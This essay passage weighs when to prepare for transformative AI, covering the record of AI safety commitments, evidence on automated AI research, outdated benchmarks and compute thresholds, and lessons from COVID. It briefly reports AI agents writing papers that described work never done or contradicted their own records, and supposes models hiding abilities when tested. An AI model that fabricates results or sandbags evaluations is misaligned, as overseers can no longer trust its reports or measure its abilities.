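Supporting particular leaders helps only if lock-in comes soon. An American president can normally serve for eight years at most, so one elected in 2028 would have left office long before a lock-in in 2046. Fair elections, independent courts and habits of open debate can last longer. The American constitution has been in force for more than 230 years. If its risk of failing had been 10 per cent a year, lasting that long would have been almost impossible, and even at 1 per cent the chance would have been only about one in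 ten. But few constitutions last that long. France also wrote its first constitution in the 18th century, and it is now on its fifth republic.

Better procedures are useful whether lock-in comes in five years, in 50 or never, because people also need good decisions about ordinary problems. That makes them the safest choice for somebody who has no idea when lock-in will come. But reforming a court system, for example, could take more than a few years. If lock-in comes sooner than that, a specific rule, such as a ban on secret control of military AI, might do more good.

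### How long AI commitments have lasted

The early record of AI commitments gives some idea of how long such rules last. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. The company presented it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready.

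Anthropic weakened its implied commitment to pause before dropping it. The first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, also allowed this if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the implied pause in February 2026, about 29 months after the first version.

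Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by citing the problem of slowing down alone, and adds that a company left behind could no longer do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when every competitor at that level can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Williams and Freund note that the company used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and tightens them if others do. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy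 to a promise it would break. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

Governments have retreated too. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026. That year's Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed these duties but did not remove them. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring, which had applied since February 2025, stayed in place.

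Some of Anthropic's commitments have also held. The company kept its existing protections against theft and against the use of its models to make biological weapons. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy and the anonymous channel for staff to report violations. Publishing a safety framework is the practice that has spread furthest. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted one, and California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks in their laws.

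| Commitment | In effect when it was reconsidered? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's implied pause | No, nothing had triggered it | Dropped |
| Anthropic's security against theft by states | No | Became a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Anthropic's existing safeguards | Yes | Kept |
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Spread to other companies and into law |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | No, mostly due in August 2026 | Postponed |
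| EU bans on certain practices | Yes | Kept |

The commitments that held were already in effect, while those that gave way would have imposed large burdens later. Once a company has built a safeguard and trained its staff to use it, keeping it takes fairly little effort. Everyone affected by a future duty has a reason to lobby against it before it takes effect. But the difference in burden may explain much of this pattern by itself, because the measures already in effect also did least to slow a company down relative to its competitors.

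Who can change a commitment also matters. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy after consulting a trust that the company set up, and Anthropic had issued three more versions of its policy by the end of May 2026. Changing the AI Act required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. They did agree to change the August deadline, but a company in Europe cannot cancel its own legal duties just because a competitor has moved ahead. Laws that bind all competitors also remove much of the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge.

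Six commitments are too few to show how often such promises fail, and most are only a few years old. If every pledge had a 10 per cent risk of failing each year, about 23 per cent would fail within 29 months, so the loss of one is not strong evidence of a higher rate. The timing of the failures is more informative. The survival calculation assumes the same risk every year, but these commitments failed as the sacrifices they required drew nearer. Lock-in would test a norm in the same way, because whoever was about to gain lasting power would have the most to gain from breaking it. If a norm had a 59 per cent chance of surviving the first five years and then an even chance of surviving that test, its overall chance would be about 30 per cent.

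## Will AI help arrive in time and be used?

If early rules tend to fail just as they start to matter, leaving the work to later, more capable AI looks more attractive. But that AI could arrive too late to help, or be bad at the kind of work the problem needs. The people in charge might also ignore its help.

### Research that a computer can score

The most encouraging evidence for waiting comes from alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in AI models, including flattery, deception and vulnerability to "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get harmful answers. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried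 again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities did not count.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at roughly $4 an hour each would have cost about $130 by then, not counting the chips for training. One researcher at $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for eight hours.

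The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and therefore partly due to luck. More strikingly, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own. In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The improved version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

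These results all depended on tests that somebody had already built. Chen and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to research whose success is hard to measure, and that agents have no goal to work toward when nobody has noticed a fault yet. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, because useful feedback is harder to get.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has a similar worry. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes an upgraded model that suddenly began solving open problems in mathematics. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries about how to train AI could come as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment too, but probably not fast enough for people to safely advance AI as quickly as those discoveries would allow. If he is right, AI help may come late even for alignment, the one task that defenders of waiting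 want people to start now.

### Research that needs judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research that is harder to score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of AI use, computing power and internet access to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

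The agents did all the engineering without help, but they lacked judgement about when they had answered a question. They tested promising ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

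Two papers are too few to show much, since an agent that could answer half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions for success. Nine agents attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

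An agent that could solve one in five such problems would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of failing all 15. But the standard was strict, since missing one condition counted as failure, and nobody measured how often human scientists would meet it. Honesty may also be improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was also the judge.

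### Inside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI report faster progress than these experiments might suggest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

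OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents finish tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The intern can handle bigger jobs because people direct it. The agents' success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

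Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that part of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. The researchers who handled the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. By the time of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that agents lacked "research taste", but one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

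Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's figures. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of this length are more than 30 times as high.

The right success rate to ask for, 46 or 80 per cent, depends on how easily somebody can spot a failure. The lower rate can be enough for a programmer, who can run the code, throw away the half that doesn't work and still save hours. A minister who asks how to prevent a coup needs more reliable answers, because there is no way to test ten of them and keep the good ones.

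### Strategy and philosophy

These experiments suggest that AI does best where people can easily check the answer. None of them tested AI on strategy or philosophy, much of which is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why this could be dangerous even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. It defines a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" as one that has no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. Training an AI to win people's approval on such a task teaches it to avoid only the mistakes they notice, so the ones they miss remain.

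Having many AI researchers doesn't solve this. If five reports each had a one in five chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong only about once in 3,000 times. If copies of one model wrote them all and shared a blind spot, all five would be wrong one time in five, and their agreement would reassure the reader just as much. People share blind spots too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because researchers get another try. Bowkis and colleagues fear that people may not get one after deploying a dangerous AI, and the same could be true of a plan for dividing up space.

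Still, parts of strategy are easy to check. Anyone can compare a forecast with what happened, or a summary of a treaty with its text. Human strategists also make many mistakes, so AI advice could be worth having long before it is reliable. But the evidence of 2026 doesn't support confidence that AI will be good at strategy before it has transformed the research that makes AI more powerful. The chance of help in the discount formula is therefore lower for the fuzzier topics.

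### Delays that more workers cannot remove

Even excellent help might come too late. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) defines "endgame safety" as work left until the last moments before AGI, or even later. Byrnes accepts that some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can check a system's code before it exists. But he rejects the argument that effort should move out of today's research because researchers in the endgame will know more. Those researchers will also be short of time, because a less careful rival may release its system first.

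Much of what researchers will need takes years, however many people work on it. Byrnes thinks new concepts are especially slow to develop, and that persuading a field to accept them can take years more, as it did with evolution and plate tectonics. Newcomers need training, and complicated tools have to be built, tested and repaired. Researchers might also discover that their whole approach is wrong when it is too late to start again.

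Suppose a programme would take five years, and one of those years cannot be shortened. If AI does the other four years of work a hundred times faster, that work takes 0.04 years and the whole programme takes 1.04 years, making it 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only five times faster. The table gives the total time for a five-year programme when different amounts of it cannot be shortened.

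| Part that AI cannot shorten | Rest done 10 times faster | Rest done 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.7 months | 3.6 months |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 1.04 years |
| 3 years | 3.2 years | 3.02 years |

Halving the fixed part can save more time than greatly speeding up the rest. With a fixed part of six months and a tenfold speed-up, the programme takes 0.95 years, which is less than it takes with a fixed part of one year and a hundredfold speed-up. People can sometimes also complete the fixed part beforehand. For example, a government could pass the law that creates an agency now and leave the agency's detailed rules to AI. This works only if the slow step can come first, which rules out ratifying a treaty that has not yet been written.

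Anthropic may already show a gap of this kind. Staff using its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Those figures would fit if roughly half the work had become 12 times faster and the other half had not changed. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence because they came from quick polls on an office chat system.

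Byrnes was writing about human researchers, and his argument applies less well to AI. Hiring a hundred times as many people means taking on less able ones and training them, whereas every copy of a trained model starts with the same knowledge. AI may also think faster, which would speed up work that has to be done in sequence. If it becomes good at forming concepts, it might do years of conceptual research in weeks. It would be harder to shorten the years people need to understand and accept the results.

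AI might reduce some of those delays too. It could draft a treaty in every language overnight, look for compromises that all sides might accept, and tutor officials individually. How much this would help depends on what is causing the delay. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days to agree on a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and it took effect that October. Governments had been discussing a test ban for years, so the negotiators already understood the subject, and their leaders finally wanted a deal. Faster drafting would have saved very little time in the years when those leaders did not want a deal.

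Early research also has limits. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought that if machine learning had stopped advancing in 2007, alignment researchers would eventually have run out of things to learn. Another thought it might be better to reach the endgame sooner, while careful companies still owned a large part of the best AI. In that commenter's example, a third of all automated research goes to safety at first, but only an eighth does two years later, after less careful companies have caught up. There is some evidence that companies can increase their safety work instead. OpenAI's researchers spent 77 per cent more working weeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, and much of the growth followed that summer's Hugging Face attack.

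### Whether governments would use it

The best AI may not be available to outsiders when they need it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had not released the models behind its acceleration. A ministry or an independent strategy researcher would have been using weaker models.

Price could be another obstacle. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than $500,000 over 220 working days. Giving 20 civil servants the same amount would cost over $10 million a year. If the cost of running a model of given ability keeps falling about tenfold a year, this will soon be affordable, but a government that waits for the price to fall will always be using AI that is only as capable as the previous year's.

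Public budgeting is also slow. US federal agencies begin planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers. An agency with funds for October 2026 started planning in the spring of 2025, long before Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-6 Astra existed. It can shift some money between uses, but it could hardly have requested what it needs now.

In Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Vaintrob warned that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI. She worried that it would be unable to respond to crises caused by AI, and that it might then adopt AI hastily and unsafely. Steady adoption beforehand would reduce both dangers.

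Government use of AI has been growing from a low base. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Their uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, rose from 32 to 282. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their assistants to federal agencies for a dollar. So access can improve quickly when a government wants it and companies are keen to sell. But these figures are weak evidence of whether a cabinet would consult AI before a major decision, since an agency can count a mail-sorting tool as a use of AI.

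Officials would also have to trust the advice the right amount. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a person. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. But professionals who regularly made forecasts, including people working in American national security, relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, which hurt their accuracy. These experiments used simple numerical advice. People might trust an AI more, and sometimes too much, if it can argue for its advice.

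Caution is often reasonable. An official who received one of the 114 papers that failed the honesty check would have been right to ignore it. Outsiders also depend on AI companies for much of the evidence about how good the systems are. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's heavy redaction of METR's report on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster, but accepts that the redaction makes METR's work harder to check.

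AI advice could even make the people who use it worse at their jobs. One of the strategy tools in Forethought's designs would produce scenarios of the future on request. A commenter with experience of scenario planning replied that the exercise is often more useful than the resulting document, because it makes senior people think about the future together. If AI did it for them, they might lose the skill and just choose from the options it listed. A government could avoid some of this by having officials write their own scenarios before they see the AI's.

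Staff at AI companies, by contrast, show little sign of reluctance to use AI. In one OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. Unlike most ministers, these researchers can see within hours whether the code works, and their employer pays the bill.

### What would settle the matter

In principle, people could check whether AI help will arrive in time for a particular problem by comparing dates. The help is in time if AI becomes good enough, officials approve and trust it, and the remaining work is finished before the problem arrives. Suppose AI can give sound advice on automated armies from January 2029, a government needs six months to approve it, and the resulting reforms take 1.04 years. The reforms will be in place in July 2030. If an army that could carry out a coup exists by January 2030, the reforms will be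 about six months late, even if AI performs as its supporters promised.

Researchers could test how good AI advice on strategy is by repeating the experiment of Kirgis and colleagues with unpublished strategy work. Graders should not know whether a person or an AI wrote each report, and some reports should contain planted errors to show how many the graders miss. If AI reports did as well as expert ones on 20 or 30 strategy questions while people still supplied most of the central ideas in AI research, waiting would look much safer. If AI companies automated their own research while AI strategy reports were still poor, the case for leaving strategy to AI would be much weaker.

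Real negotiations will provide evidence about delays. The talks on autonomous weapons are due to produce a text by 2028, and diplomats can already use AI to draft and translate. If diplomats and others start finishing negotiations like these in half the usual time, Byrnes's argument will be much weaker.

Governments could test their own use of AI within a year. A ministry could run an exercise based on a three-week crisis and record how long its staff take to get permission to use the newest model. Half of the teams could receive good advice from the AI, and the other half advice with a serious hidden mistake. This would show whether officials change their plans when the AI is right and refuse to when it is wrong.

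## Which preparations lose value and which keep it

People who can't count on AI help arriving in time have to prepare with what they know now, and some of what they build will be of little use when they need it. In a 2014 essay on work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent disaster on that scale), Ord weighs nearsightedness, which favours working later, against four reasons to work earlier.

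Course setting means noticing that an effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it will need generalists, every year before anyone notices adds to the waste. Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a university degree, or a change that makes an organisation less likely to collapse. Growth increases the amount of labour available later. Money invested at a few per cent above inflation might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, and Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of other people's work. The remaining reason to work early is serial depth, which means that some work has to be done in sequence, as in building a skyscraper.

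Ord guessed that specific research done early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early growth or a change of direction could produce ten times as much. He therefore advised people to put more effort into growth and changes of direction over the next decade, and to leave more of the research on particular dangers to the decades after that. He allowed for exceptions, because some early research is needed to find out whether a danger is real, and a movement with nothing concrete to show may struggle to keep its supporters.

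### The advice in hindsight

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts. The median respondent gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among a group of leading researchers. He concluded in 2014 that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, between 2039 and 2049. His own median date for transformative AI is now 2038, so his forecast has hardly moved. But if AI takes over AI research in 2027, Lifland's median date, that will be only 13 years after Ord made his estimate. In that case, anyone who had followed Ord's schedule exactly would have turned to specific research in 2024, with three years left.

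We can estimate what Ord might have advised for a shorter timeline by spreading his two guesses evenly over 30 years. Specific research then loses about 7 per cent of its value for each year it is done early, and growth gains about 8 per cent. An hour spent on growth is therefore worth a hundred times as much as an hour of research with 30 years to go, less than five times as much with ten years, and about twice as much with five. Training a recruit for two years would use up most of that remaining advantage. Ord would probably still have favoured growth with ten years to go, but with much more research alongside it, and with five he might have told people to hire experienced researchers and start at once. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that longer timelines give people more time to build up resources, and that direct work to prevent an AI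 takeover probably does the most good if AI is closer to two years away than ten.

Specific research since 2014 has a mixed record. Nobody could have studied the faults of today's chatbots in 2014, because researchers published the transformer, the design behind them, only in 2017. But that same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two video clips showed better behaviour. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. The method stayed useful because it didn't depend on the kind of system being trained. It also helped make chatbots profitable, which probably hastened the arrival of the AI that people were preparing for.

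Growth has done well by comparison, as the field of AI governance shows. Twelve years later, the Effective Altruism Forum, which carries a copy of the Global Priorities Project's essay, asked its readers whether they should have put even more into growth. One reader was reluctant to question a clear success, but thought that promising growth efforts had lost talent and money several times. Another would have put more into building the community. They are hardly neutral, since many of the forum's readers belong to the movement that this growth built.

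### Tests that wear out

People need evaluations, or tests of what AI systems can do, to decide when a system has become dangerous. A good test can become useless within two years. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The test had lasted 14 months and had needed a major repair in that time because Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

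OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems checked by paid programmers, in August 2024 and gave it up about 18 months later, in February 2026. It had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so by then a higher score might have meant only that a model remembered more of the answers. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. Those roughly 82 problems made up about one in six of the whole set.

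If a hard test lasts 14 months, keeping one on hand for the next ten years will take about nine of them. Paying for a team that writes tests therefore makes more sense than paying for any particular test. Such a team could produce a new test quickly even at a late stage, especially with AI help, while a government that had bought only the tests would first have to find people to write one.

Tests for dangerous abilities lose value in a different way. Suppose a test measures whether a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. As long as every model fails, the test gives some reassurance. Once models pass, it can no longer rule out the danger, though the first pass serves as a warning. The test can become unreliable sooner if a model recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do. Keeping old models limits the loss, since researchers can run new tests on them too.

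Research on one model's faults loses value in much the same way, because the next model may not have those faults. This loss matters less than it used to. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested found remedies for ten known faults within two days, so people can often redo such work late, provided somebody has noticed the fault and built a way to measure it.

### Numbers written into law

Legislators often use a numerical threshold to set who must comply with a law, and advances in technology can make that threshold outdated. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Legislators chose this figure in 2023. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July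 2025, France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving companies a way to challenge the presumption. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the European Commission still had not committed to changing it.

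*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the largest model's training compute would be only a tenth of the largest model's total 20 months later. Raising the threshold would help only for a while. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26, so a threshold ten times as high would still cover about half as many models.

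A threshold based on training compute can become outdated even if the models it covers are as dangerous as before. If a model trained with 10^25 calculations could help somebody make a weapon in 2023, it can still do so in 2028, unless defences have improved. But regulators will have far more models above the threshold to supervise, most of them much less capable than the leading ones. A rule that covered only the ten largest models would never need updating, but it would stop covering a dangerous model once ten larger ones appeared.

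The threshold can also miss models it should catch, because a developer can train a smaller model and let it calculate for longer each time it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which an ability that would normally need 10^26 training calculations, ten times the European threshold, might need only 10^24, a tenth of the threshold, if the model does more work when it is used. None of the existing regimes that *Beyond Training* compares imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses after training. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to notice the model first. Raising the threshold to spare ordinary models would make it miss more models of this kind.

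American controls on computer exports show how a fixed technical threshold can lose its value as technology improves. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces a threshold measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992, exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By March 2002, the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000, almost a thousand times as high, having doubled about once a year. Under the 1992 limit, exporters would have needed a licence for an ordinary desktop computer of 2004, which ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

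Even so, buyers could get round the limit by linking small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the federal audit office, found that clusters built from ordinary parts had reached 70,000, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government and industry experts told the auditors that the measure was "outdated and invalid". A study for the Commerce and Defense departments had already called it a poor standard in 1995. The United States and other exporting countries did not agree on a replacement until December 2005, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) describes it as in use by June 2006.

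Officials therefore revised the number five times in about seven years but took ten years to replace the measure. Congress had slowed changes by requiring the president to justify each one in a report. In January 2001, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he had to keep them under the statute.

The AI Act is better designed in this respect. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold and add other indicators when necessary to keep up with the technology, which the Commission can do without a new law. These updates take little work, but the Commission still has to make them. A threshold can also be revoked before it becomes outdated. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it 15 months later.

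### Masks and a vaccine

The COVID-19 pandemic tested several kinds of preparation. In 2019 Canada closed an emergency warehouse in Regina and threw away two million expired N95 masks. Early in 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 masks and 5 million expired ones. Officials thought a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. More than 2,000 of the stockpile's ventilators were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed.

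Expiry was only part of the problem with the American mask stockpile, which would have been tiny even if every mask had been new. The United States had handed out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. Most of the expired masks that government scientists later tested still filtered properly. A government can avoid most expiry by rotating its stock. If masks last five years, it can sell the oldest fifth to hospitals each year and buy the same number of new ones, which costs little because hospitals would have bought masks anyway.

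Replacing masks late was easier for countries that had factories. Chinese manufacturers increased their daily output about twelvefold during February 2020, while countries without factories had to wait and bid against one another. That favours keeping production capacity as well as stocks, but capacity also needs upkeep, and the ability to run a factory can lose its value faster than the building. In 2012 the American government contracted Emergent to keep a vaccine plant in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. When the plant had to make COVID-19 vaccines in a hurry, workers contaminated a batch of up to 15 million doses.

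Vaccine research kept its value much better. The surface protein of a coronavirus changes shape easily, and a vaccine works best if it shows the immune system the shape the protein has before the virus enters a cell. In 2013 researchers learned to hold a similar protein in that shape on RSV, a common respiratory virus. They then adapted the idea to MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, and in 2017 published a method that changed just two of the protein's building blocks. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020. Within two days, American government researchers and the company Moderna had settled on a vaccine design using the same two changes, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech also used these changes in their vaccine.

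The MERS vaccine itself was of no use against COVID-19, but the method and the expertise to apply it were still useful. Researchers were also lucky that the pandemic virus was a close relative of one they had studied. The specific changes they made to the MERS protein might not have worked against an unfamiliar kind of virus, though the more general idea of fixing a protein in its early shape had already carried over from RSV to MERS. A general idea is therefore more likely to be useful, but it leaves more work for later. Masks work against almost any respiratory virus, even one nobody has studied, so the research could not have replaced them during the first year.

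### Plans for a world like today's

A detailed plan can go out of date even if its technical assumptions hold, because it also depends on who will be in charge and how they will make decisions. *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, 2025), by Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, describes three orders in which AI's effects might come.

On one path, AI suddenly begins to improve itself in a world much like today's. Present institutions are still in charge, so it makes sense to prepare them for a coordinated slowdown. On a second path, AI transforms the economy first. By the time anyone builds AGI, people have learned by trial and error to manage AI agents, and AI has become a major political issue. But many people have lost their jobs, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may hold power. On the third path, AI first changes how people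 find information, make decisions and coordinate. Ambitious agreements could then become possible, and plans built around how people make decisions today would lose much of their value. This path could also go badly if AI assistants misled many people.

A plan might have a particular ministry receive a warning, call in its experts and advise the cabinet within a month. This could work well on the first path. If AI has transformed the economy, the ministry may have lost its best staff to industry and be months behind events. If AI has changed how people make decisions, the cabinet may have better sources of advice than the ministry. In a short post about the article, Lizka Vaintrob warns that if people prepare for a "normal" world and turn out to be wrong, most of their work could be close to worthless. They might wish they had prepared instead for inadequate governments, or for a moment of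 enormous political will to act.

The three researchers are unconvinced by the case for betting on the sudden path anyway, which rests on the same reasons that favour concentrating on early arrival dates. Today's systems already seem close to ones that could transform parts of society, technologies rarely advance in one large jump, and people may not be well placed to help if everything happens at once.

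Suppose a plan designed for one path is worth 100 if that path occurs and 10 otherwise, while a more general plan is worth 50 on any path. The specialised plan is better only if its path is more than about 44 per cent likely. If there are three equally likely paths, the specialised plan is worth 40 on average, so the general plan is better.

Events in 2026 have already made some plans out of date, such as those written in 2024 on the assumption that presidents and voters would hardly notice AI. Plans that assumed governments would still work roughly as they did remain current. AI can redraft plans quickly, so they are among the easiest preparations to replace late. Officials still need practice, however, so an exercise held now may be worth more than the plan itself, as with scenario planning.

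### How fast research and influence fade

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to quantify these losses. Their model has a single funder who controls all the money meant to reduce risks from AGI. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save. As either research or influence grows, the chance that AGI will go well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. They used a computer to search for the spending schedule that gives the best chance, averaged over the possible dates of AGI.

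In the model, influence fades by about 25 per cent a year, which gives it a half-life of 2.8 years. Other companies, including new ones, may overtake those that a funder knows. Research fades by about 3 per cent a year, a half-life of 23 years. Cook guessed these rates, and spent as little as five minutes on some of the model's inputs. He also guessed that only 1 to 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. At 3 per cent a year, 43 per cent of all research from 2022 would still be useful by then, so that rate makes sense only if much of the research is about something more general than those models.

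Ord had listed political influence among the resources that keep their value best, because its owner can redirect it. The two views are compatible if they concern different kinds of influence. A respected adviser to a parliament can work on whatever problem comes up, while a friendship with the head of one AI company is useful only as long as that company matters. Someone who knew people at every leading AI developer in October 2022 would have had no contacts at xAI or DeepSeek, since neither existed before 2023.

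These rates matter much less if AGI comes soon. Suppose that it has the same chance of arriving every year, that the average wait is N years, and that a preparation fades at a continuous rate d. The share of its value left when AGI arrives is, on average,

1 / (1 + dN)

If the average wait for AGI is 12 years, influence keeps 25 per cent of its value and research keeps 74 per cent; if it is three years, they keep 57 and 92 per cent. People who expect AGI soon therefore have less reason to avoid preparations that fade quickly. This is consistent with the model's result that heavy early spending, as if AGI were close, can be right when influence fades fast and research is a poor substitute for it.

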